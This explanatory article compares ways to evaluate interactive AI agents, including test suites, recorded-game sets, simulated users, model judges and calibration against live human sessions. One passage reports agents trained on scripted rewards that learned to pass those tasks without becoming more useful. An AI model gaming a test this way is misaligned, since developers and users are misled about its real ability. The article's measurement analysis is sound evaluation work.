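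The team then checked how well the suite and two cheaper measures reproduced the ranking of agents from live evaluation:

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Success on scripted tasks, scored by a program | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

Accuracy at predicting human actions is a poor substitute for live evaluation because it weights every action equally. Doing nothing for a moment counts as much as grasping the right object, and idle moments are much more common.

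The published p-values imply that the comparison covered only about 20 agents. With so few agents, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.93, so the suite's advantage over scripted tasks could be partly due to chance.

A better argument against scripted tasks is that agents can learn to pass them without becoming more useful. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes agents trained on the scripted rewards of six such tasks. They scored poorly on a later version of the suite, while agents trained with human feedback beat larger agents that had only learned to imitate people. This version had 162 scenarios from sessions in which people had tried to challenge the agent. Such scenarios are good for finding weaknesses, but the success rate on them probably understates how well an agent does in ordinary use.

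The suite can't test a back-and-forth conversation, because the player who gave the instruction stands still once the agent takes over. An agent that sensibly asks which candle the user means gets no answer. Developers also have to restore the exact starting state, which is feasible for a game or a folder of code but much harder for a robot in a kitchen or an agent that sends emails. The team's best agent was too large to run in real time, so nobody could check its score against live sessions.

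### Why CerealBar's fixed test set shows a smaller gain

Suhr and Artzi tested their agent both live and on a fixed set of recorded human games. Its score on the recorded games rose by at most 6.7 points, while its live accuracy rose by 15.4 points. The recorded-game score, called success weighted by stopping distance, falls the farther the agent stops from where the human stopped, even if it selects the right cards.

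The two scales measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent accounts for less than half of the live gain. Suppose an agent that selects the right cards earns 1/(1 + d) points, where d is the number of cells between its stopping point and the human's. An agent that stops two cells away earns a third of a point, though a human judge would probably accept the execution. If the agent always stopped two cells away, selecting the right cards for 80% of instructions instead of 60% would raise its score only from 20 to about 27.

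The recorded instructions also differ from the live ones because people wrote them for human followers. After the first round, all the new training data came from instructions to the agent, so the agent had more practice with the kind it received in live use. A fixed set like this can catch a bad version before anyone plays with it, but there is no formula for converting its 6.7 points into points of live accuracy.

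### Setting up a simulated user

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a profile, a goal and some background knowledge. For example, the user might be an impatient customer who wants to return an item and has the order details. The agent and the simulated user then exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation or reaches a limit. The simulated user can also click through web pages or get information directly through software queries. Some queries return invented problems, such as a missing button for starting an exam, so developers can test rare situations without changing real accounts.

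With GPT-5.4 as the user, 100 conversations with a shopping agent exposed 79 distinct failures when the simulator could both browse and send queries, 69 when it could only browse, and 64 when it could only send queries. In one case, the agent asked for an order number. The simulator with both abilities gave only the number, and the agent failed to find the order. The browsing-only simulator volunteered other account details it had picked up along the way, so the agent succeeded. A simulated user that says too much can therefore hide a failure that real customers would run into.

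However, language models identified and grouped these failures, and the total doesn't show how many customers each failure would affect. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't linked their measures to success in deployment. They did test whether the messages seemed human, using 75 conversations with real customers and 75 from each simulator. Annotators took the combined simulator for a person 18.7 percentage points more often than the query-only one and 6.3 points more often than the browsing one. The smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

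Simulated users for coding agents can reveal what they want in stages. In *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated first-time contributor might ask for a bug fix, then ask the agent to keep it separate from other changes and explain it. The designers fix these requirements in advance, and a separate program controls when the simulated user may mention them. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting, completed the original task and met all the added requirements in 48 of 100 cases.

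That doesn't mean it would satisfy 48% of users. The tasks are harder than a random sample because the designers looked for ones that a reference model could solve by itself but failed once the user's requirements were added. The designers also say that satisfaction among real people must be validated separately.

### How agents do with real people instead

The most direct evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. A program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Two groups of researchers kept the tasks and the checking program but replaced the simulated customer with people.

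Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to interact with an agent on all 165 tasks, with three people per task. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and reached 77.8% with some. These models usually gave all the relevant details at once and were more patient than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%.

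Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success rate as well as overestimate it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were set by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. American participants then did the same tasks with the same agent. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

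Averaged over all levels, the success rates were 50% with the simulated user, by design, and 45.2% with Americans. The gap at individual levels was larger, averaging 15.1 points, but overestimates on some tasks canceled out underestimates on others in the overall averages.

I don't find the result for the hardest tasks very convincing, because the runs used to pick them also supplied the simulated success rate. A task that the agent normally completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks probably failed every run by chance. The overestimate at the 60% level is harder to explain this way. The agent's average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so I would expect new runs of the tasks at the 60% level to go slightly better, not worse.

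Changing the simulated user can also make an unchanged agent look better. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulated user along with the agent could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

A single simulated user also can't show that an agent works better for some people than for others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 participants in that age group spoke AAVE. The simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 points for SAE speakers.

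The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24% and the user alone for 62%. A developer working from simulations would therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution errors and too little on misunderstandings. But the participants were acting out assigned tasks, and some of their mistakes may have come from misreading the task description. Real customers know what they want to return, so they wouldn't make those mistakes.

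### Making simulated users more realistic

More detailed profiles can help. For *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people had 909 conversations with nine language models, which tutored them in math or helped them write documents. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user and rate the assistant, and compared its ratings with people's. They calculated the correlations over 27 groups of conversations, such as one model's conversations about math problems of one difficulty:

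| | Math tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user without a detailed profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with the best type of profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o rating the original human conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The last row shows how well GPT-4o judged sessions with real users, so the drop in the row above comes mostly from simulating the user. The drop is larger for writing, where people bring more of their own ideas.

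Much of the 0.70 correlation could come from separating the two Phi-3 models from the other writing assistants, which people rated similarly. A simulator that put those two models' six groups at the bottom and ranked the other 21 groups at random would average a correlation of about 0.52. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to rate 18 assistants, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for their interaction with users in the writing task. That score would give a developer little help in choosing among those 17.

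The simulated conversations cost about ten cents each, compared with $5 to $7 for the human ones. But the simulated users' profiles, including details such as how long each person's messages were, came from the human conversations. A developer entering a new field would have to pay for some human conversations first.

Prompting a model to behave more like a person can make it a worse substitute for real users. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on what they had learned about real users and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more human, but the gap in agent success between simulated and real users, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 points. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users, and four models trained to imitate users or humans did no better.

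Simulated users are especially poor at expressing dissatisfaction. In the planning study with 146 people, Wang and colleagues also collected 1,856 conversations with simulated users:

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a user's turn, in tokens | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Conversations where the user promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
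| Top rating for practical utility | 59% | 99.7% |

People reading the simulated conversations gave only 83% of them the top rating for practical utility, so the simulated users rated even their own conversations too generously. The comparison with real users is less exact because real users had a different mix of tasks and assistants. Real users also reported more false statements by the assistant, perhaps because they asked for specifics such as weather forecasts and web links, which the assistants often got wrong.

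### Where model judges are harsh or lenient

A model judge can be too generous on one question and too strict on another. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as people who had just talked to the customer-service agent. On average, the model rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the users did, more than half the length of the scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. But it rated task completion 0.15 points lower, so developers need a separate correction for each question. These averages don't show how often the model and the user agreed about a particular session.

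τ-bench's own program disagreed with users much more sharply. Users considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the sessions that the program failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the program misses what matters to users. That is partly right, since it accepts only one final state of the database and can't distinguish a correct refusal from other outcomes. But customers can't see the database. If the agent promised a refund and never issued it, the program would be right and the satisfied customer wrong. A person with access to both the conversation and the database could settle such cases.

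High correlations like those in SimulatorArena can hide both leniency and errors about individual sessions. A judge who rated every assistant two points too high would still rank them perfectly. Averaging ratings within each of the 27 groups, with about 17 conversations per group, also smooths out much of the disagreement over single conversations. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 42% of cases.

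Dou and colleagues found no sign that any of five model judges favored its own answers, but Arena found a strong self-preference. The tasks and models differed, so developers should test the judge they plan to use for this bias. Long agent sessions are probably harder to judge than these conversations. On the OpenHands platform, a language model that read the whole log predicted users' ratings less well than simple models with 15 features.

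### Calibrating substitutes with live sessions

Substitutes are worth having because they let developers run the same test on every version overnight, include situations that few users would create, and find serious failures before release. If an agent can't handle a simulated customer who is patient, polite and supplies every detail, there is little point in testing it with real customers.

A simulated user with a fixed prompt can't show how people adapt to an agent, because it doesn't learn. Developers could give it a memory of earlier sessions, but they would then have to check that it learns the way people do. Its goals also come from whoever wrote the prompt, whereas real users choose their own tasks and may change their minds when they see the result.

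Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers can then check whether the ranking of agents stays the same. The same sample can correct the simulated success rate. Here is an invented example in which an agent does 200 randomly chosen tasks, once with a person and once with a simulated user:

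| | Succeeds with the person | Fails with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the simulated user | 110 | 40 |
| Fails with the simulated user | 15 | 35 |

The agent succeeds 75% of the time with simulated users and 62.5% with people, so the correction is −12.5 points. If it also succeeds in 75% of thousands of other simulated sessions, the corrected estimate is 62.5%, with a 95% margin of about 7.1 points. The 200 human sessions alone give the same estimate with a margin of 6.7 points, so applying the full correction makes the result less precise. Weighting the simulated results optimally, as in prediction-powered inference, reduces the margin only to about 6.2 points.

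Simulation is therefore more useful for comparing versions than for estimating live accuracy, but only if the gap between results with simulated and real users stays about the same across versions. The gap could change if, for instance, developers train the new version on simulated conversations and it comes to rely on users who volunteer every detail. Repeating the 200 paired tasks with the new version would measure the change in the gap to within about 10 points, which is precise enough to show that the simulator is badly misleading but not to confirm a simulated gain of five points.

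The live sample should come from tasks users actually request, because a sample of the simulator's own tasks can't reveal that the simulator has the wrong mix. It should also include many different users. Developers can turn failures from these sessions into new replay scenarios, as DeepMind did with sessions in which people challenged the agent. They should also keep the old scenarios so that they can compare later versions of the agent with earlier ones.
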